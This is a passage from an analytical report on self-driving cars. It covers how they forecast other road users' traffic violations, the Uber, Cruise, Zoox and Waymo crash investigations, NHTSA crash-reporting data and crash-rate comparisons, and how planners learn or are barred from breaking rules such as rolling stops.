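| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.6 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two | 2.7 to 3.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 4.1 m/s² |
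| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

For about four seconds, the software forecast that the woman would either stay where she was or move up the next lane with the traffic. She was actually walking across the road. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

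Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop, so its last chance to stop in time came roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact. At that moment the software still classified the woman as a cyclist in the next lane.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but was designed to wait one second before responding. Uber called this delay action suppression. It gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, and Uber said it had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit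 her at 39 mph.

Braking immediately would have slowed the car substantially, even though it was too late to stop. If the software had braked at 7 m/s² starting 1.2 seconds before impact, with the faster build-up of braking that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 23 mph.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing of the road, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

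The NTSB attributed the software's part in the crash to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". However, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the software could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict her path away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian. It never labelled her one. The crash therefore resulted from two design choices together: the software assigned goals on the assumption that people use the road lawfully, and it discarded her tracking history whenever her label changed. She might have survived if only one of these had been present.

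It was foreseeable that someone would cross there. The wide median had bricks laid in a pattern that looked like a footpath and signs prohibiting crossing, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and dropped action suppression. It also let the car brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't prevent. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 labelled the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The table suggests that braking at less than 3 m/s² would have been enough at that point. The new version included other changes, so the simulation can't show which changes mattered.

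Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which had been the reason for the delay. This is only partly reassuring, because by then Uber was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. In 17, the car avoided her without having to stop, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the true results would probably have been somewhat worse.

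### A speeding car in San Francisco, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car began an unprotected left turn (a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the driver would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. An emergency function called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The driver then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

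The forecast was reasonable if the lane was the only evidence, since drivers in a right-turn lane usually turn right. But the driver's speed was evidence against a right turn. On a curve with a radius of 12 m, typical of a right turn at a city corner, a car with 8 m/s² of grip can do about 22 mph. To slow to that speed from 40 mph, the driver would have needed 14 m of emergency braking, or 28 m of braking at 4 m/s². Cruise's filing doesn't give the distance between the cars, so it is impossible to work out when the turn stopped being feasible. Software can continuously check whether a turn is still feasible, just as it checks whether a driver can still stop at a red light.

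The software could measure that the driver was speeding, but it still relied on the driver to obey the lane marking. In the rural stop-sign recordings, drivers who approached well over the limit had about twice the odds of not stopping. Speeding doesn't prove that a driver will break another rule, but it is a reason to trust that driver less.

By the time the reflexive planner acted, it had no good option. Stopping protected the car if the other driver turned right but left it exposed if the driver went straight, and driving on would have had the opposite effect. Cruise said its software "had to decide between two different risk scenarios", which is a fair description of the last moment but not of the moment before the turn. A car 50 m away arrives in 4.5 seconds at 25 mph and in 2.8 seconds at 40 mph. Waiting to turn would have been safe whether the other driver turned right or went straight.

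Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrank its service area after the crash. It released new software on 6 July and then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise said the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The recall covered 80 vehicles, and all of them had received the update before Cruise filed the recall.

Cruise and the regulator, NHTSA, described the defect differently. In the recall report, Cruise wrote that its car might not react well enough to a road user "violating demarcated lane usage and operating at excessive speed". The NHTSA wording quoted in *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) mentions neither violation and describes software that could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little to a sudden change. Cruise pointed out that police had found the other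 driver most at fault.

NHTSA had opened a special investigation of the crash in August 2022, according to Euronews (2022). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says that NHTSA suggested the recall notice and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". So the agency treated a wrong forecast of an unlawful manoeuvre as grounds for a public recall notice, even though the driver who made the manoeuvre bore most of the blame.

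Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, on the hard braking that NHTSA later investigated, describes the risk as a collision with someone following closely behind. In the June crash, the hard stop instead exposed the car to danger from ahead by leaving it standing in the intersection.

### Las Vegas in 2025 and Santa Monica in 2026

A Zoox crash involved the opposite mistake. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph in Las Vegas when a car slowly pulled out of a driveway at right angles to the robotaxi's lane. The software predicted that the car would keep coming. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car, but the car had stopped to yield and the two collided. Nobody was hurt.

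Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that led the software to plan a path it couldn't revise in time. The other driver obeyed the law, though they crept forward before stopping. Drivers often do this at driveways, and it looks much like the start of pulling out, just as a rolling stop looks like a full one until the last metre.

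Zoox found within two days that the problem arose only above 40 mph. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 35 m to stop from 45 mph, compared with 16 m from 28 mph, so a wrong forecast is much harder to recover from at the higher speed. The company updated its whole fleet by 17 April and recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

In January 2026 a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl crossing midblock near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five cars lined up at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its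 front right corner.

This case is more about what the car should have expected from people it couldn't see than about misreading someone in view. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. In NHTSA's summary, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes the SUV as stopped in a queue at a stop sign. Double-parked cars at drop-off time suggest more strongly than an ordinary queue that children are about to get out.

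Waymo said its software detected the girl and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026). The company also cited its own model, in which a human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (EVMagz, 2026). If the model driver started at the same speed as the Waymo, this comparison covers only reactions after she appeared, not the earlier speed that NHTSA is asking about. Assuming a half-second response and 8 m/s² braking in both cases, a car needs 7.4 m to stop from 17 mph and 3.5 m from 10 mph. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

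Some other recent investigations concern the software's own violations, including NTSB's inquiry into a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin.

### Missing categories, overconfident forecasts and late corrections

The Tempe software had no crossing goal for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and because its label for the woman kept changing, it had no other way to forecast that she would cross. Better probability estimates wouldn't have helped, because the forecasts didn't include her crossing. The fix was to let observed motion override the label. If something has moved sideways across two lanes, the software should expect it to continue, however it is labelled.

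A bus kept going in Mountain View, a car went straight in San Francisco, and a driver stopped in Las Vegas. These were ordinary outcomes that a forecast could have included, but the software, or the planner that used its forecasts, relied too heavily on one alternative. Retraining the predictor can change the probabilities, but the more general remedy is contingency planning, which keeps a safe option available in case the less likely outcome happens. The Google car could have waited for the bus with almost no inconvenience. The Zoox would have had to slow down earlier, which is a bigger drawback at 40 mph but still a small one.

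Predicting more violations also wouldn't have prevented all of these errors. It would have helped in Tempe and probably in San Francisco, but in Las Vegas the software already overestimated the chance that the other driver would pull out in front of it.

Late correction made the first two kinds of error worse. In Tempe the lateness was partly deliberate, because Uber had accepted a one-second delay to reduce false alarms, and the car travelled about 19 m in that second. In San Francisco the car responded quickly, but it was already committed to the turn. A correction helps only while the car still has somewhere safe to go, so forecasts need the closest checking before a turn or merge begins.

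### What single crashes can't show

Investigators start from a crash, so they see that an assumption failed but not how often it held. Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. If the risk per turn was constant, one event in that many turns is consistent with a true rate between about one in 22,000 and one in 5 million. The count also does not distinguish turns that involved a speeding car in a turn lane. If 95 of every 100 such drivers turn right, a forecast like the one that failed in June 2022 is usually correct, and a planner that ignored the lane would be wrong more often.

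The companies' simulations of their repaired software have a related weakness, because Google, Uber and Cruise each reported improvements after studying their own crash. Engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can nearly always write software that avoids it. A better test is whether the new version handles crashes its designers haven't seen, without braking needlessly for other road users.

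A company's earlier incidents may not reveal its next failure. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and between September 2016 and the fatal crash the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. Other vehicles had hit Uber's cars in 33 of them, 25 times from behind, which would have suggested that tailgating was the fleet's main danger. None of the 37 was a collision with a pedestrian crossing the road, as the fatal crash was.

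## Crash records of driverless fleets

To find out how well self-driving cars cope with other people's violations in general, researchers have to count crashes across a whole fleet and divide by the miles it drove. In the United States, the counts come from the Standing General Order, a crash-reporting rule that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. Companies can choose whether to publish their mileage. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes it, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the others.

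### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current crash-reporting rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply only to companies that NHTSA has named, including carmakers, parts suppliers and robotaxi operators. There were 106 such companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise.

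A company must report a self-driving car's crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle is towed, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist is struck. It reports lesser crashes monthly, but only if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, or if its car was the only vehicle involved or was the one that struck something.

Since June 2025, a company no longer has to tell NHTSA when a driver bumps its stopped robotaxi and does $500 of damage. The agency set the damage threshold for reporting to filter out many such crashes because they seldom help it find defects. They are also the crashes in which the other driver is most likely to have followed too closely. A fall in reported rear-end bumps since then therefore doesn't mean that fewer are happening.

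The order also counts crashes that the self-driving car contributed to without making contact, for instance by braking so hard that two cars behind it collide. Waymo leaves these crashes out of its comparison with human drivers because police data don't list vehicles that weren't hit. This makes the two sides comparable, but it also leaves out one way that overcautious braking can hurt people.

A report has a narrative and a form that records facts such as the car's movement before the crash, the damage, the airbags and the worst alleged injury. The company writes the narrative and may ask NHTSA to withhold parts of it as confidential. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, press coverage and complaints, but it rejected proposals to require independent verification, saying this would delay reports. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874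 a day per violation.

The narratives sometimes omit facts recorded on the forms. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the narratives of about 2,450 crashes and checked the results against the forms. In 512 cases the form named a police agency, but at least 46 percent of those narratives didn't mention police. In 26 crashes the recorded contact areas showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, working from the company's narrative, identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

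### Crash rates by type of crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo calculates the benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It raises the benchmark's injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

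*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of driverless and human crash records for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Rules at the time required companies to report almost every crash, however minor, while statistics on human drivers include only crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the crash narratives, removed events such as crashes on private property, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each of the remaining 736. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

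In the table, a ratio of 0.5 means half as many crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals for Waymo's figures are calculated here from the crash counts alone, treating the benchmark as exact.

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Ratio, to June 2026 | IIHS ratio, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
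|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,023 | 182 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Intersection (IIHS: side impact and angle) | 404 | 15 | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 0.52 (0.42–0.64) | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.03 (0.00–0.10) | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |

These ratios reflect both how well a car avoids causing crashes and how well it avoids crashes that others cause. Human statistics count each two-vehicle crash twice, once per vehicle, and usually only one of the drivers started it. A car that never started a crash but reacted to other people's mistakes exactly as an average driver does would therefore have a ratio of about 0.5 for two-vehicle crashes and zero for single-vehicle ones. As a rough guide, only a two-vehicle ratio clearly below 0.5 is evidence that a car copes with other people's violations better than an average driver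 would.

Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 0.04 times the human benchmark. Even if that benchmark were four times too high, human drivers would have had 101 such crashes, about 50 of them started by someone else. Robotaxis driving empty, with no passengers to injure, can't explain the difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo had only 12 intersection crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, against an expected 241.

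The IIHS ratio of 0.39 is compatible with better-than-average responses to violations but, unlike Waymo's figures, doesn't demonstrate them, because its interval includes 0.5. Taken alone, it would also fit a car that never starts an intersection crash and responds to red-light runners no better than anyone else. Teoh and colleagues set a harder test for Waymo by counting crashes without injuries, including every "maybe", and not raising the human figures for unreported crashes. Their sample was also much smaller, with 23 crashes in this category.

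### Who started the crash

Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the self-driving car was the primary contributor to each crash. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, they judged that the car was not the primary contributor in 54, may have been in five and was in five. For Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, they judged that the car was not the primary contributor in 32 of 41 crashes.

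By that count, someone else mainly caused 84 percent of Waymo's crashes and 78 percent of Cruise's. These shares are only a rough guide to how often another driver's violation started the crash, because the researchers didn't record which rule anyone broke, and a driver can contribute most to a crash without breaking one. The researchers also worked from the companies' narratives, and although people may be harder to sway than Jang's language model, they can't code facts that the companies left out.

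Courts and insurers settle fault in some cases, but the federal data don't include their decisions. Waymo doesn't publish fault either, saying that it is a legal determination. Instead, it cites a study it took part in with the insurer Swiss Re, which looked at liability insurance claims. People make these claims when they hold the other side responsible. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers. Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the American insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible loss data on causation and cost before insurers price automated miles differently.

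### What a forecast could have changed

Engineers can't tell whether better prediction would have prevented a crash just from knowing that another driver caused it. They also need to know how early the violation became visible and whether the self-driving car still had room to avoid the collision.

On 16 November 2026, two Waymos were stopped at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them. The impact pushed that Waymo into the other one in the next lane, and it also struck the vehicle behind. Three people went to hospital, and the SUV's driver was in critical condition. Police said speed may have been a factor but had no estimate of it, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

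A perfect forecast would have helped little there. A stopped car needs 1.8 seconds to move 5 m at the acceleration assumed earlier for a car waiting at a side street, and an SUV doing 25 m/s (56 mph) covers 46 m in that time. The Waymo also had vehicles beside and behind it. Waymo cars had likewise already stopped in 28 of the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. In such cases, only earlier choices could have mattered, such as where or how abruptly the car stopped.

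A self-driving car can do slightly more about a driver who crosses the centre line if it is moving. On 26 July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo, according to Waymo's federal report 30270-16028, summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. A driver who has just hit someone may swerve or lose control, so the first collision could have warned the Waymo, but only if its sensors had a clear view and enough time passed between the two impacts. Neither is known.

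Head-on crashes are also where Waymo's advantage is least certain. Its cars were in nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The driver who ran a red light and hit a Waymo in San Francisco in November 2023 is a better candidate for prediction. The Machine Record places the crash at Folsom and 11th streets at about 10:40 p.m. and lists it as federal report 30270-6579. The fleeing car then hit two pedestrians on the sidewalk, one of whom had major injuries.

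How early the Waymo could have recognised that the other driver would run the light depends on the view at the corner. A self-driving car that is travelling at 10 m/s, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 11 m to stop, so it must recognise the violation at least 1.1 seconds before it would reach the other car's path. At that moment, a car running the light at 25 m/s is still 28 m from the crossing point and clearly unable to stop at the line.

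At an open corner the sensors would have that view. But if a building stands 7 m from each car's path, the self-driving car sees only 19 m up the cross street when it is 11 m from where the paths cross. It would detect the car running the red light too late to stop, though braking would still reduce the impact. Approaching more slowly would help, but would delay the car at every green light. Sirens from the pursuing police might give an earlier warning even when the view is blocked.

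In the third kind of crash, another vehicle hits the driverless car from behind. Waymo reported that one of its cars was slowing for a stop sign in Las Vegas in July 2026, with its right turn signal on, when an SUV coming up behind it began to move right. The SUV hit the Waymo's rear right side, then a utility pole, and rolled back into the Waymo. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record reproduces Waymo's report (30270-15896) with the day and street names blacked out.

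The Waymo was driving lawfully, and the SUV's driver didn't allow for it. Software that notices a car approaching too fast from behind can often give its driver more time by braking earlier and more gently. From 13 m/s (29 mph), braking at 4 m/s² stops a car in about three seconds, while braking at 2 m/s² takes twice as long and starts 21 m earlier. Waymo's narrative omits the car's braking rate, both vehicles' speeds and the distance between them, so it is impossible to judge whether gentler braking would have helped. It is also unclear from the narrative whether the SUV's driver broke a rule. Police rarely settle that question as clearly as they did in the Denver crash that Metzger reported, where they cited the following driver.

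### Whether self-driving cars are hit from behind more often

Early crash data gave self-driving cars a reputation for being hit from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 16 actual or simulated rear-end collisions, and in all but one, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that being rear-ended was the most common type of crash for self-driving cars with a safety driver in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022, and accounted for 29 percent of their crashes. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites researchers who consider the most representative crash pattern to be a self-driving car stopping suddenly and getting hit.

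These figures are shares of crashes, and one type's share can grow because other types become less common. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 percent of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended driverless Waymos at 0.60 times the human rate. They report this as 40 percent lower, but the estimate is based on 13 crashes and its interval runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the true rate could be the same as for human drivers. The difference was larger for crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead, which occurred at 0.09 times the human rate (0.02–0.37).

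Waymo's larger dataset doesn't separate rear-end crashes in which the Waymo was struck from those in which it struck another vehicle, but Jang's results allow an estimate. Across all operators, Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as the struck one (0.05–0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human-driven cars. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, other drivers hit the Waymo in about 79 of them. In the human benchmark of 169 crashes, the human-driven car would be the one struck in about half, or 85. By this estimate, Waymos are hit from behind in injury crashes about as often as human drivers are, with an uncertainty range from a quarter less often to a sixth more often.

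The records don't show that self-driving cars are hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars, at least at Waymo. But Waymo's fleet reduces intersection injuries by 96 percent and hardly reduces crashes in which its cars are hit from behind. There are several competing explanations for this weakness.

One possible explanation for a ratio close to 1 that doesn't involve a software fault is that city taxis stop often, as Google's early cars did.

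Braking style may also contribute to rear-end crashes. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that deceleration raised the odds that a crash was a rear-end collision by 49 percent in autonomous mode, but found no such effect in conventional mode. Because the study compares crashes only with other crashes, it can't show how often ordinary braking ends safely. NHTSA's investigations of Cruise and Zoox provide stronger evidence. They found that hard braking contributed to particular crashes, but not what share of all rear-end crashes it contributed to.

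Jang tested the braking explanation by comparing how often self-driving and human-driven cars were stationary at impact. In same-direction sideswipes, 65 percent of the self-driving cars were stationary, against 6 percent of the human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, the figures were 52 and 65 percent, and Jang concludes that the data don't show an effect of braking style. The test is weak, however, because a car that brakes abruptly may be hit while still rolling, and a larger share of the self-driving cars were moving when they were hit. The federal form records a car's movement before the crash but not how hard it was braking, so its data can't be used to test the explanation directly.

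Reporting differences produced part of the early pattern. Teoh and colleagues judged that 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes in the federal data were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Waymo estimates that both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph in 41 percent of its reported collisions. Human drivers rarely report such contacts. Some early studies were also unclear about which vehicle hit the other. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that one of them linked automated mode to more rear-end crashes without specifying whether the self-driving car was in front.

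Finally, self-driving cars may stop where the driver behind expects them to roll through. Most drivers in the stop-sign recordings didn't come to a full stop, so someone following a Waymo to a stop sign may be planning to roll through after it. This explanation is plausible, but none of these crash datasets counts rear-end collisions at stop signs separately.

### Disputes over the benchmarks

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for that city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported injuries raises it to about 1.9. With the same correction, the two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the remaining gap in San Francisco must have another cause.

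Geography is the most likely reason the IIHS and Waymo benchmarks differ. The IIHS researchers used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's method compares driving in more similar conditions, but it relies on a model that Waymo's own researchers developed. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90 percent lower than its own benchmark and would be about 64 percent lower than the corrected IIHS figure.

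Road type also makes the comparison less certain. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can calculate how much of the advantage comes from slower streets. Results also varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 3 percent more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

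Empty cars distort the injury comparison because a robotaxi without passengers has no one inside who could be injured. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes injure someone. This effect applies to the severity of crashes, not their number, and doesn't change the airbag figures.

The benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a fair picture of how people drive, but add that beating the benchmarks doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says it can't build a crash-rate benchmark for attentive drivers like NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

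### Crashes that didn't happen

The federal crash data don't include red-light runners that a self-driving car avoided. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 drivers who run a red light across its path and avoids 990 of them. The data would include ten crashes, the same number as if the fleet had met only 20 such drivers and crashed with half of them. Comparing the fleet's crash rate with the human benchmark solves this problem only if the fleet and the human drivers meet violators equally often.

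Counting near misses would give a more direct answer. When NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026, it rejected proposals to collect data on near misses and fleet mileage because of the extra burden on companies. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects that isn't designed for comparing companies, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. False alarms, such as a robotaxi braking hard for a driver who was going to stop anyway, also appear in the reports only if they lead to a crash.

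## Whether a self-driving car may break the same rules

A self-driving car has to predict that human drivers will roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit. Whether it should do the same is a separate question, but software that learns from human driving tends to learn both to predict these violations and to commit them. NHTSA has examined some traffic violations by driving software as possible defects.

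### How software learns to roll through a stop sign

Many developers train planning software by imitation, adjusting a model until the path it chooses for its own car is close to the path a human driver took in a recording. Prediction models learn from similar recordings in a similar way. A forecast that another car will roll past a stop sign at walking pace is useful, but if a planner chooses that path for its own car, the car breaks the law.

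In most of the stop-sign counts, the majority of drivers didn't come to a full stop. Suppose that 38 percent of the drivers in the training data stop, 50 percent roll through at 1.5 m/s and 12 percent pass at 4 m/s. A planner that copies the most common behaviour will roll through. One that minimises its average squared error in speed will drive at about 1.2 m/s, so it won't stop either.

Developers can filter rolling stops out of the planner's training data and leave them in the predictor's. Britain's draft principle on data from drivers who follow traffic rules makes sense for the planner. But filtering can leave a biased sample. Drivers stop more often when another vehicle is nearby, so the remaining examples may mostly show people stopping for traffic, and the planner could learn to stop for cars but still roll past the sign at an empty intersection.

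A large model that both predicts other road users and plans the self-driving car's path needs finer filtering of its training data, because one clip contains examples for both tasks. Developers can keep other cars' violations as examples for prediction and remove only the recording driver's path from the examples the model learns to copy.

### Penalties and rulebooks

Developers can also build the law into the planner's choice of path. Manas and colleagues describe planners that rule out illegal manoeuvres, for instance by disabling lane changes in a no-passing zone. Other planners allow violations but penalise any path that includes one.

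Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a street with a solid centre line. The planner adds one point for each second of delay and 20 points for crossing the line, so the car crosses if the predicted delay is more than 20 seconds. This is sensible behind a van, but the same planner will also cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist on a hill if this saves 25 seconds. If engineers lower the penalty so that the car waits less behind vans, it will also cross solid lines more often in other situations.

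Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, rank the rules by importance. The planner compares paths on the most important rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties on the rules above it. Manas and colleagues describe a later version that puts every rule into a ranked class, so the planner can always determine which of two rules matters more.

The table shows three ways to deal with the van, all of which avoid a collision.

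| Path | Leaves 1 m beside the van | Stays out of the oncoming lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Yes | Yes | Until the van leaves |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | 2 s |
| Cross the line when the other lane is clear | Yes | No | 6 s |

If the rulebook ranks clearance first, the lane rule second and progress third, the car waits behind the van, perhaps for an hour. If progress ranks above the lane rule, the car goes around the van, but it will also cross the line to save one second behind a cyclist. A ranking can't make the car cross only when the wait would be long.

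Engineers can write exceptions into a car's driving rules. For example, a rule can require the car to stay out of the oncoming lane unless a stationary obstruction blocks its own lane. Traffic codes contain such exceptions too. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state traffic laws, which bans stopping in an intersection except when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic.

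### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla programmed a rolling stop deliberately. On 20 October 2020 it released the function to a small group of customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, so it is not an ADS. The function let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without stopping first, but only if:

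1. the driver had enabled it in the FSD profile settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
4. the software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. the car had sufficient visibility on the approach;
7. every road entering the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a full stop. Motor Authority reported that the driver had to choose the "Assertive" profile over two milder ones, "Chill" and "Average".

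Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles across all four of Tesla's car lines. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, since the software was working as designed. Firmware release 2021.44.30.15 disabled the function, and Tesla planned to send it over the air from early February.

Tesla wrote that entering an all-way stop without stopping "may increase the risk of collision", and NHTSA described a similar risk in its acknowledgement. Neither explained why the seven conditions weren't enough. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and went on if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Tesla nevertheless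 told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed.

The function allowed rolling stops at up to 5.6 mph, well above the 2 mph Musk cited. At 5.6 mph a car has about eight times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph, and the Iowa State researchers who studied rural intersections would have counted it as not stopping. Fifteen months without a known collision is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Tesla's report doesn't give the number of rolling stops. Even a million rolling stops without a crash would be compatible with a true rate of about one crash per 330,000 stops.

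A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included driving straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane and not stopping completely, and that the software didn't always follow speed limits. Disabling one function hadn't made the cars comply at intersections.

### The investigation that opened in 2025

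On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The table shows the main types of violation. Its rows overlap because some complaints allege more than one.

| Alleged violation | Owner complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
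|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an intersection on red, or failing to stay stopped | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

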